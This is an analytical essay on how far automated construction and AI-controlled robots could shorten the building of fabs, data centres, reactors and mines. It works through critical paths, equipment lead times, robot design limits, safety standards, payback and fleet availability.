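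The cost and schedule of a copied fab still depend on the people who build it. The Tom's Hardware article on fab costs reports that a fab costs twice as much and takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. TSMC could bring its drawings and suppliers to Arizona, but not enough of its experienced installers. Robots that had already fitted out a fab in Taiwan could be shipped with their software. They might close this gap faster than a training programme would, though local codes and inspections would still differ.

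Data centres are easier to copy. A large one consists of many halls with the same arrangement of racks, cooling and backup power, so the builder repeats the same work within a single project. This also lets a company open the first halls while it is still building the rest.

The fastest projects avoid some of the construction. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large computer cluster in Memphis running in 122 days. The company used an empty factory, so it didn't need to build a new shell, and it brought in gas turbines because the site did not yet have enough grid power. An automated construction industry could build the shell, but it would face the same shortage of grid power.

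### What has to change at every site

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Building Company* (2025) imagines a firm that sells a 75,000-square-foot warehouse from a catalogue. Before construction starts, a drone and a rover survey the customer's field and collect soil samples. An AI then adapts the plan to the site and simulates every step 10,000 times. The story is fiction, but adapting the standard design to the site is realistic, because even a catalogue building needs foundations that suit the ground.

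Soil can vary across a single site, so a factory might stand on shallow footings at one end and need piles at the other. Engineers can design the foundations quickly once they have the data, and AGI could presumably do it in minutes, but drilling the boreholes and testing the samples still take time.

Earthquakes change the frame as well as the foundations. As a first approximation, engineers calculate:

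*sideways force = earthquake coefficient × weight of the building*

For a 50,000-tonne building, a coefficient of 0.05 at a quiet site gives a sideways force of 2,500 tonnes. A coefficient of 0.3 gives 15,000 tonnes, which requires a much stronger frame. Designers can keep one design by making every copy strong enough for the worst site, which wastes material at the others, or by putting the building on flexible bearings that reduce the shaking. Reactor designers usually choose a maximum ground motion and a range of soils, then check that each site falls within them.

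Grid and water connections depend on the site. One plant may be next to a substation and a river, while another needs 50 kilometres of power line and air-cooled equipment. Owners can avoid much of this variation by choosing similar sites, but the best sites will run out if construction grows many times over.

Mine designs are the hardest to reuse because the layout depends on the ore. The depth and shape of the deposit determine whether miners dig a pit or a shaft, and the strength of the rock limits how steep a pit's walls can be. The processing plant has to suit the ore too. A mill that handles 100,000 tonnes of ore a day could produce at most 1,000 tonnes of copper if the ore contains 1% copper, and at most 500 if it contains 0.5%. Some minerals may also need finer grinding or different chemicals. Mining companies can standardise trucks, workshops and some crushers, then arrange them differently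 at each mine.

### What sets the pace when labour is plentiful

If a builder could bring in as many capable robots as the site would hold, some jobs would finish much sooner, but several kinds of waiting would remain.

Concrete needs time to harden. Engineers usually specify its strength after 28 days, and an ordinary mix reaches about two-thirds of that in a week. Builders can continue well before the concrete reaches full strength, so curing rarely adds 28 days to a project. But if a tall wall needs ten pours with three days between them, the waits add up to nearly four weeks. Faster mixes and factory-cast parts can shorten this. Very thick foundations can also crack if they heat up or cool unevenly, because the hardening reaction gives off heat.

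Equipment can take much longer. In the mid-2020s, buyers often waited two years or more for a large transformer, and some waited longer for a gas turbine. Orders spent much of this time in a queue, because the few factories that made these machines had full order books. If a transformer is due in month 30, finishing the building in month 10 does little to help the site open sooner.

Permits can delay the start of work. Micron announced its New York chip campus in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a long environmental review. Even in China, builders poured the first concrete at Zhaoyuan 15 months after the government approved the project, according to World Nuclear News, though they presumably spent part of that time preparing the site.

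New mines have the longest lead times. Recent mines took more than a decade on average to get from discovery to a completed feasibility study. Planning and permits then took about 1.8 years, and construction and start-up about 2.6. If robots halved that last stage, they would save 1.3 years out of roughly 17, or 8%. Companies spend much of the first decade waiting for better prices or funding, and they would move faster if metal were urgently needed. But geologists would still need to drill, study the results and decide where to drill next.

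Part of commissioning is running the plant and watching it. Sanao-1's tests included a continuous run of 168 hours, according to NucNet. More robots on site would not shorten that week-long test, and a fault may mean repeating it.

### The critical path of one reactor

Many of these delays overlap, so the total delay is less than their sum. The *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent tasks, sets the shortest possible duration of a project. Speeding up a task outside that chain doesn't bring the opening forward.

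Construction of Taipingling 1, another Hualong One in China, began at the end of 2019. The builders completed hot testing, in which they run the plant's systems at working temperature before loading fuel, in September 2024. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in February 2026 and entered commercial operation that April, according to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*. The whole project took about 76 months, including 19 after hot testing.

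Those dates don't show how long each earlier step took, so the following split is illustrative. Suppose the structures took 30 months, the main equipment also arrived in month 30, and installation took 20. Another seven months of testing up to the end of the hot tests, plus the 19 that followed, make 26. If robots make site work *s* times as fast, then:

*total time = the longer of (30 ÷ s) and equipment delivery + (20 ÷ s) + 26*

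| Case | Structures or equipment, whichever is later | Installation | Testing and approval | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 30 | 20 | 26 | 76 |
| Site work twice as fast | 30 | 10 | 26 | 66 |
| Twice as fast, equipment in month 15 | 15 | 10 | 26 | 51 |
| Ten times as fast, equipment in month 15 | 15 | 2 | 26 | 43 |
| Ten times as fast, equipment ready by month 3 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 31 |

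Doubling the speed of site work shortens the schedule by only 13% if the equipment still arrives in month 30. If the equipment also arrives earlier, the schedule shrinks by 33%. If robots work ten times as fast and there is no wait for equipment, the project still takes 31 months, nearly all of it for testing and approval.

The 26 months for testing and approval is probably not a technical minimum. Sanao-1 is the same design and took 64 months in total, a year less than Taipingling 1. The 2005 US nuclear study allowed 6 to 12 months for commissioning, and with 12 months the fastest case would take 17 months instead of 31. The delay at Taipingling may have had causes that better planning or quicker repairs could remove. Robots might also find and fix faults faster, but the operators would still have to satisfy a regulator before loading fuel.

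A plain factory has a shorter critical path because it needs fewer safety tests and less specialised equipment. Faster site work would therefore cut a larger share of its schedule. Faster site work would help most on a solar farm that already had its panels, permits and grid connection.

### If automated industry also makes the equipment

Proponents can reply that equipment lead times result from limited industrial capacity. If robots can staff factories, they can also make transformers, turbines and reactor vessels, and more factories would shorten the queues. This is a good reply where full order books cause the delay. Binder's preferred growth estimate already allows for some delay to equipment and buildings.

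Standardised designs would help here too. If every plant uses the same model of transformer, a manufacturer can build one before anyone has chosen its site. The owner then pays to keep some equipment in storage, but a fast-growing industry would soon use it.

Some manufacturing steps are slow even without a queue. The thick steel parts of a reactor vessel need long periods of heating and controlled cooling, and only a few presses in the world can forge the largest pieces. Automated industry could build more presses, but it would need to do so before it could make more of these pieces, and the presses would need buildings, foundations and power. Equipment is therefore likely to limit growth most in the early years, when existing factories have to supply both new plants and the machinery for making more equipment.

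Long lead times delay growth but don't necessarily set its rate. If a mine takes three years to build and demand for metal doubles every year, companies must start enough mines now to supply eight times today's demand. They can do this if they have the deposits, machinery and money, and trust the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, they would have either too little metal for three years or mines that nobody needed.

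Permits depend on governments rather than factories. Vernon, writing mainly about houses, expects faster construction to create pressure for faster permits. Waiting a few weeks for a permit seems acceptable when a house takes months to build, but absurd when it takes a day, and a builder with an idle robot crew would complain. He suggests that inspectors could watch video from the robots and ask for corrections at once. This could also work for much of an industrial building. It is less likely to speed up decisions about radiation, water supplies or who has to live next to a mine, because people aren't arguing about the construction work itself.

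Vernon also argues that interest can make up to half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes ten years or more to build, and that faster construction could halve that cost. This is possible, but only at a high interest rate. If the owner spends evenly over ten years, interest reaches half the total at about 12.5% a year. At 7%, interest makes up 31% of the total, and cutting the build to five years would lower the total by about 17%. That is still about twice the 8% saving that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate implies for doubling the number of reactors built.

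The quickest way to increase mineral supply would be to expand existing mines. Their owners already know the ore, and the sites have roads, power and often some of the permits. Robots could widen a pit or add a second processing line while exploration continued elsewhere. How much extra metal this could supply depends on what is left in each deposit, and poorer ore needs more digging and machinery per tonne of metal.

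## What it takes to build the robot bodies

Robots can speed up site work only if they are built to survive it. Most robots today work indoors, on flat floors, in clean air and close to a power socket. On a building site they would have to cross mud and rubble, keep running in rain and dust, and reach work that may be 15 metres up.

### What a site demands

The targets below are rough estimates for a machine that takes over handwork. Cranes would still lift the heavy pieces.

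| Need | Rough target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 30–50 kg | A 12-metre reinforcing bar 20 mm thick weighs about 30 kg |
| Reach | 2 m, from a base that can rise 15 m | Many frames, pipes and ducts are overhead |
| Sealing | IP67, a grade in an international code for enclosures | Keeps out all dust and survives half an hour under a metre of water |
| Running time | 10 hours, or a battery change within minutes | One site shift |
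| Ground | Drive on 15-degree slopes and level itself to work | Temporary ramps and unfinished ground |
| Position | 2 cm for driving, 1–2 mm for joining parts | Bolt holes leave little room for error |

A robot's strength depends on how it produces force. The strongest factory arms lift 2,300 kg, but they weigh about 11 tonnes and need a solid floor under them. A common hydraulic arm for subsea vehicles lifts about 120 kg at its full reach of 1.9 metres and weighs only 100 kg, because the pump sits elsewhere on the vehicle. But hydraulic arms can leak and are harder to control precisely than electric ones, so a site robot might use hydraulics for its boom and electric motors for its wrists.

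A strong arm can also tip its own base over. The machine stays upright as long as:

*arm weight × its overhang + load × its overhang < base weight × distance from its centre to the tipping edge*

A 1,500 kg base whose centre of gravity is half a metre inside the edge of its tracks resists tipping with a moment of 750 kilogram-metres. A 300 kg arm centred 1.2 metres beyond the edge and a 100 kg load 2.5 metres beyond it produce a tipping moment of 610, so the machine stands. If the ground slopes 5 degrees down towards the arm and the base's centre of gravity is 0.8 metres high, the resisting moment falls to about 645 and the safety margin almost disappears. Folding legs solve the problem, but the robot has to set them down and lift them again every time it moves.

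Heavy machines are harder to power than light ones. A 20-tonne excavator burns around 150 litres of diesel in a ten-hour shift. That fuel weighs about 130 kg and yields roughly 550 kilowatt-hours of useful work. A battery that could deliver the same amount would weigh more than three tonnes. An excavator can carry that weight, since it needs a counterweight anyway, but recharging the battery in an hour would take 550 kilowatts at a site that may not have a grid connection yet. Hydrogen fuel cells are another option, and Komatsu's *Japan’s first on-site PoC test of a hydrogen fuel cell-powered hydraulic excavator* (2026) describes a trial. A humanoid uses only about half a kilowatt, so swapping small batteries is enough.

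Battery life already limits small robots. In a press release on a tunnel trial with a four-legged robot (reposted by Washinmura, 2026), the software firm Pocket Queries and the contractor Konoike say the improvements still needed include longer battery life, better footing on uneven ground and more stable communications.

Precision suffers when the arm sits on a moving base, because the errors combine:

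*error at the tool = √(base position error² + (heading error × reach)² + arm error²)*

If a surveying instrument locates a robot's base to within 3 millimetres and its heading to within 0.1 degrees, the heading error alone can move the tool by 3.5 millimetres at a reach of two metres. The arm adds another millimetre of error. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 4.7 millimetres, which is too much for a bolt hole. The robot therefore has to drive to roughly the right place, find the hole with a camera and correct its aim. DECN (2026) reports on a four-legged robot that does this to set up a surveying prism, using a camera at the tip of its arm to centre the prism over a reference point.

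Cameras and lidar work poorly in thick dust and heavy rain. Radar works in both but gives a much coarser picture. At 30 metres, a typical vehicle radar with a 10-centimetre antenna can separate objects only if they are more than a metre apart (about 2 degrees), while a good lidar can separate objects about 5 centimetres apart. Driverless mine trucks combine radar and lidar, and slow down or stop when visibility is too poor for their sensors. A site robot could do the same, but it would lose some working time.

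### A slow planner and a fast controller

An AI model that can plan a job is usually too slow to control the motors, so developers split the work between layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes a typical arrangement. A planning model breaks a request into steps, passes each step to an action model in ordinary language, and checks whether it worked. The action model turns each step into movements. The planning model can also mark the camera image to show the action model where to act, as in *VP-VLA* (2026). A third layer, a conventional controller, regulates each joint.

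| Layer | What it decides | Typical rate | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The next step, and whether the last one worked | Every second to every ten seconds | The machine waits |
| Action model | The path of the arms over the next second or so | 5–200 times a second | The tool misses something that has moved |
| Joint controller | The force and speed of each motor or valve | 100–1,000 times a second | The tool hits the work too hard, or a walking robot falls |

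The need for a fast bottom layer is easiest to see when a tool touches something stiff. Until the controller reacts, the force rises roughly as:

*force = stiffness × speed × delay*

If a robot moves a steel tool towards a steel plate at 20 millimetres a second and the stiffness is 100 newtons per millimetre, a 2-millisecond delay in reacting to contact lets the force reach 4 newtons. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the force reaches 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg sack. With a one-second delay, it would reach 2,000 newtons, enough to break the tool or the part. Balancing also requires fast reactions. If a humanoid's weight is centred a metre above the ground, a small lean grows almost threefold every third of a second.

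The planner can run in a distant data centre, because a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to it, but the lower two layers have to run on the machine or close by. If the network drops, a well-designed robot finishes a safe step, lowers whatever it is holding and waits. That is simple for an excavator, which can rest its bucket on the ground, but a crane holding a beam in the wind needs enough intelligence on board to finish the lift or set the beam down.

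Models that run on the robot itself are improving. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents three models from Google DeepMind: a planner, a large action model and a smaller action model that runs on board. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* reports that fewer than 200 examples are enough to adapt the small model to a new robot. If that also held for construction machines, which are much less like laboratory robots, a manufacturer could change a machine's arms without retraining it from scratch.

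### What the 2025 and 2026 models achieved

Gemini Robotics 1.5 controlled three different robots, including a humanoid, with one set of learned parameters. Its developers tested it on a benchmark of 230 tasks. It did considerably better on tasks with several steps when the action model reasoned in words before the robot moved. Skills learned on one robot also carried over to another. But the special training that helps this transfer did less for the humanoid, possibly because its body differs most from the others, and a boom lift with arms would differ from them even more.

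Splitting a robot's control between a slow model and a fast one can raise its success rate as well as its speed. *ZimaBlue* (2026) compares a slow model that plans 24 movements at a time with a version that adds a fast model to correct those movements as new images arrive. The fast model helped most on tasks where the scene kept changing. The quickest version, which compresses the pair, succeeded 75.0% of the time, only 2.8 percentage points less than the uncompressed pair. Someone would still have to deal with the one task in four that fails.

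In July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2 extended control from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body. Parada describes the humanoid Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it on a low shelf. It tied knots and sealed a plastic bag with five-fingered hands. Parada says the robots still need to move faster and that the team is working towards human-level dexterity. The tasks last several minutes, while many fit-out jobs take hours.

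*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner, when shown frames from a video of a task, chose the right one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did much better at finding the moment when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels almost half a metre in that time. The planner is therefore good enough to time the start of the next job, but a force sensor or a limit switch should be used to stop the arm pushing. Judging progress may be harder still on a building site, where a leaking pipe joint can look finished.

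### Working near people

A robot has to stop before it reaches a person who walks towards it. Safety engineers work out the distance it needs from both speeds:

*safe distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + machine speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin*

Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If an excavator's bucket moves at 3 metres a second, and the machine takes half a second to react and another second to stop, the safe distance from a person is 5.9 metres, including a margin of half a metre. Halving both the bucket's speed and the stopping time cuts the distance to 3.2 metres. Better AI could shorten the reaction time, but a machine with several tonnes of moving steel would still take time to stop. On a site crowded with people, robots would have to work slowly or keep stopping.

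Different standards cover different machines:

- ISO 10218, which a committee revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and includes rules for working beside people.
- ISO 17757 covers autonomous earthmoving and mining machines. It leans heavily on controlling who enters the area where they work.
- ISO 25785-1, which a committee began drafting in 2025, is for robots that have to balance to stay upright.

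Balancing robots need their own rules because the usual emergency stop doesn't work for them. When the power to an industrial arm is cut, brakes hold it still, but a humanoid may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment of some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

Robot makers commonly design a protective stop to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Hansen and Xu report that their planner stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Such a planner adds useful protection, but a successful demonstration falls far short of showing that it meets that failure rate. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Makers therefore usually back up the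 AI with a simple scanner and stop circuit, whose reliability they prove from the known failure rates of the parts.

A site with no people on it would avoid most of this. Its owner could fence it, as mines fence off their driverless trucks, and let the machines run at full speed. The difficult period is when robots do most of the work but electricians still walk among them.

### Converting machines that already exist

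The quickest way to build a robot body is to add sensors, a computer and a radio link to a machine that contractors already own. DeepX, a Japanese company, sells a single unit containing satellite positioning, communications, a controller and a status light. Contractors can connect lidar and an emergency-stop circuit to it as they automate more of the work. The company has fitted it to machines from several major manufacturers.

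Converting an existing machine into a robot leaves the most expensive part unchanged. A 20-tonne excavator can lift several tonnes and work in mud for thousands of hours a year, and mechanics and spare parts are available in most countries. Manufacturers sell several hundred thousand excavators a year. According to Oitzman, excavators often make up a quarter of a contractor's fleet.

Manufacturers are also developing their own systems. Construction Digital's *Hitachi’s Physical AI Project Focusing on Excavators* describes training AI on operators' lever movements, camera footage and work instructions. At a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026, Zoomlion presented what it called the industry's first AI excavation robot of its kind (Zoomlion, 2026). In Singapore, Kajima and JTC are testing heavy equipment with nobody at the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026).

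But a converted machine can do only what the original could. Software can't make an excavator bolt a beam or connect a cable, and machine operators are a small part of the workforce.

### New machines with arms

Binder's demolition robot and boom lift, each fitted with arms, are meant to fill that gap. Both start from machines that contractors already trust.

Demolition robots weigh from about half a tonne to 11 tonnes. They run on tracks, stand on folding legs and carry a hydraulic breaker that can smash concrete. Operators control them remotely inside smelters and nuclear plants, where heat or radiation keeps people away. Most draw power through a cable. Their arms can't do fine work such as starting a nut on a bolt.

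A typical boom lift can carry two robot arms. Its basket holds at least 230 kg, and two electric arms that can each lift 20 kg weigh about 130 kg together, which leaves at least 100 kg for tools, electronics and the parts they handle. Sway is a harder problem, because a long boom moves by centimetres when the arms push or the wind blows. Hadrian X, a bricklaying machine with a 32-metre boom built by the Australian company FBR, deals with this by continually correcting for the boom's movement at its head while it places blocks.

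In 2024 the Japanese railway operator JR West introduced a robot similar to the boom-lift sketch, with two arms on the boom of a truck that runs on rails. It can lift 40 kg and work 12 metres up, where it paints steelwork and cuts branches. A person in the cab controls it, seeing through its cameras and feeling some of the force on its arms. A boom with arms can therefore do maintenance outdoors, at least when it runs on rails and a person makes the decisions.

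Nobody sells such a machine for general construction, so its price is a guess. The first ones might cost $100,000 to $500,000, since a boom lift or demolition robot can cost more than $100,000 before new arms are added. They could become much cheaper if factories made tens of thousands of them a year, as they do with boom lifts.

### Humanoids

Humanoids are the cheapest of the three and can go wherever a person can. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the child-sized G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. The American company 1X lists its household robot NEO at $20,000.

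Robots at these low prices are not very strong. Each of the G1's arms can hold 2 to 3 kg, about the weight of a cordless drill, and its battery lasts around two hours. The new Atlas from Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026, is much closer to what a site needs. It can lift 50 kg briefly and 30 kg repeatedly, has an IP67 rating, runs for about four hours and changes its own batteries. Boston Dynamics has not published a price.

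Hands are a weak point. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the motors in a robot's fingers are small, often heavily geared, and work close to their force limits. The force the fingers apply can therefore differ from the force the controller commanded. Mounting tools directly on the arm avoids this, but then the humanoid needs a different arm for each job and loses some of its advantage.

Production is growing from a low base. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Figure and 1X, both American companies, have opened factories with the capacity to make about 10,000 a year each. Tesla has spoken of making a million, but it has missed its earlier targets. Most of these robots are meant for homes, laboratories and factories, so making more of them would not help a contractor who needs a machine that can carry reinforcing bars through mud.

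| Route | Payload | Price | Production | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted excavator | Several tonnes | About $150,000–300,000 before conversion | Several hundred thousand excavators a year, few of them converted | Can't do handwork |
| New machine with arms | Perhaps 20–100 kg | Perhaps $100,000–500,000 at first | A few specialised machines | Nobody has built a general version |
| Humanoid | 2–50 kg | $13,500–20,000 for light models | Thousands in 2025 | Strength, sealing and working life |

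### Site trials in 2026

Besides the humanoid that patrols Torch Tower, Shimizu is testing robotic arms that have learned to paint by imitating people, according to DECN. Shimizu says the machines can do several kinds of task (Quirke, *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*, 2026). But *Japanese contractor Shimizu carries out full-scale field trials of AI robots* (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026) describes humanoids for inspection and separate arms for painting, so the trials have not yet shown one robot moving between jobs.

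Kajima has gone further with deployment, beginning a full-scale rollout of autonomous mobile robots on its sites in November 2026 (Hải Ninh, 2026, *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI*). On its office projects, it has also hosted a prototype system from tmsuk that installs suspended ceilings. One robot fixes the hanging bolts, three carry and join the long metal bars, another adds the shorter bars, and a sixth places the panels. Each has a motorised base that adjusts by millimetres. The tmsuk system is the clearest alternative to a humanoid because each robot has a body made for one small job.

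Other firms want general robots for work that would never justify a specialised machine. The Japanese bridge builder Kawada is testing a humanoid that sorts and carries reusable bridge-building parts, according to Báo Xây dựng's *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages*. An equipment yard seems a sensible place to start, because it is more orderly than a construction site and few people have to wait if the robot is slow. Robots still have difficulty in unfamiliar buildings. DECN's *BRI and Partners Test Dual-Robot AI Collaboration for Post-Disaster Building Surveys* (2026) reports that a two-legged and a four-legged robot needed significant human help to inspect columns and walls.

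### When a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The general formula, leaving out running costs, is:

*weeks to repay = price ÷ (hourly wage × hours a week × output compared with a person)*

The robot has to replace 1,000 hours of labour. Working 168 hours a week, it takes 5.95 weeks to do this at human speed and 23.8 weeks at a quarter of human output. The table adds some less favourable cases and a larger machine.

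| Machine | Output compared with one person | Hours a week | Weeks to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 robot | Equal | 168 | 6 |
| $30,000 robot | A quarter | 168 | 24 |
| $30,000 robot | A quarter | 60 | 67 |
| $300,000 machine | A quarter | 168 | 238 |
| $300,000 machine | Four times | 168 | 15 |

Slow robots can still be a good investment if they are cheap and the site stays open at night. A heavy machine has to do the work of several people to be worth buying. Excavators already do, but this is unproven for a boom lift with arms.

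Supervision can cost as much as a robot saves. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed replaces $7.50 of labour an hour. If one person on $30 an hour supervises four such robots, that also costs $7.50 an hour per robot, and the owner saves nothing. With 20 robots per supervisor, the cost falls to $1.50, and the payback time is 30 weeks, compared with 24 without supervision. AGI could take over the supervision, but the owner would then pay for computing.

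The robot also has to last long enough to pay for itself. At a quarter of a person's speed, a $30,000 robot would need about 4,000 hours, or 24 weeks of continuous work, to replace $30,000 of labour. If it lasted only 2,000 hours, it would replace $15,000. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The forearm broke down most often. A car plant is dry and has a level floor, so a humanoid on a building site would probably wear out sooner.

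### Ten machines that depend on one another

Breakdowns matter more when robots work in sequence. If ten machines all have to run at once and their failures are independent, then:

*availability of the whole line = availability of one machine^10*

| Each machine | All ten together |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 3% |

The bottom row uses the 70% uptime that Foundamental expects humanoids to reach before builders buy them in large numbers. That might be acceptable for a robot working alone, but a chain of ten such robots would rarely run.

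Repair time matters as much as the number of breakdowns. A machine that takes four hours to repair reaches 99% availability if it runs for 396 hours between failures. If the repair takes two days because the part comes from another city, the machine has to run for 4,752 hours between failures to reach the same availability.

Breakdowns cause less delay on real sites than in the table, because crews can build up stocks between steps. If a rebar-tying robot is a day ahead of the concrete pump, it can stop for a day without delaying the pour. Spares help even more. With 12 interchangeable robots at 95% availability, at least ten are working 98% of the time, compared with 60% for ten robots and no spares. But the two spares must be able to do any of the ten jobs. With ten kinds of specialised robot, the owner would need ten spares to cover every job.

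This is a strong argument for general-purpose machines, even if each one is slower than a specialised machine. Human workers offer the same flexibility today, because a foreman can send a labourer to help another crew within minutes.

### How much of this is new

Binder's view that nothing here needs new science holds up well for each part taken separately. Driverless trucks run day and night in dusty mines. Arms with sealed joints handle hot castings in foundries, and manipulators work for years in seawater. Control models in 2026 can plan a job, check whether it worked and move two arms at once.

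Each of these machines gets something from its surroundings that a building site doesn't provide. The truck has a maintained road, the foundry arm has a concrete floor and mains power, and the subsea vehicle has a cable to a ship with a crew. Nobody has yet shown a single machine that carries its own power over rough ground, climbs to the work, joins parts to within a millimetre or two in the rain, and does this for thousands of hours without an operator. The likely obstacles are wear, leaks, heat, vibration and cost, all of which engineers know how to reduce, given enough testing.

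A new heavy machine commonly takes three to five years from first design to volume production. Engineers build prototypes, test them through at least one winter and summer, redesign what breaks, and order tools for the factory. Bedrock moved faster because it didn't change the excavator's body. According to Oitzman, Bedrock's machines spent a year on active sites under human supervision before they ran with no one in the cab.

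AGI could sharply cut design time and learn from every robot in the fleet at once. Testing can also run in parallel. A thousand robots working around the clock would accumulate three million hours in 18 weeks, but someone would first have to pay for a thousand robots of an unproven design. Each robot would also be only 18 weeks old, so the test would provide little evidence about wear in the third year.

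Writing the rules may take longer than building the machines. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, came 14 years after the previous version. Governments have begun to prepare. Jacqueline Poh, chief executive of the Singapore government agency JTC, wants to work out with the Japanese builder Obayashi what a "robot-ready" site looks like. Japan's infrastructure ministry has set up a consortium to bring AI-run machines into river and road works. It had 213 members in late November 2026 and was due to hold its founding meeting on 1 December, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Ministry Forms Industry, Academic and Government Body on Physical AI in Construction* (2026).
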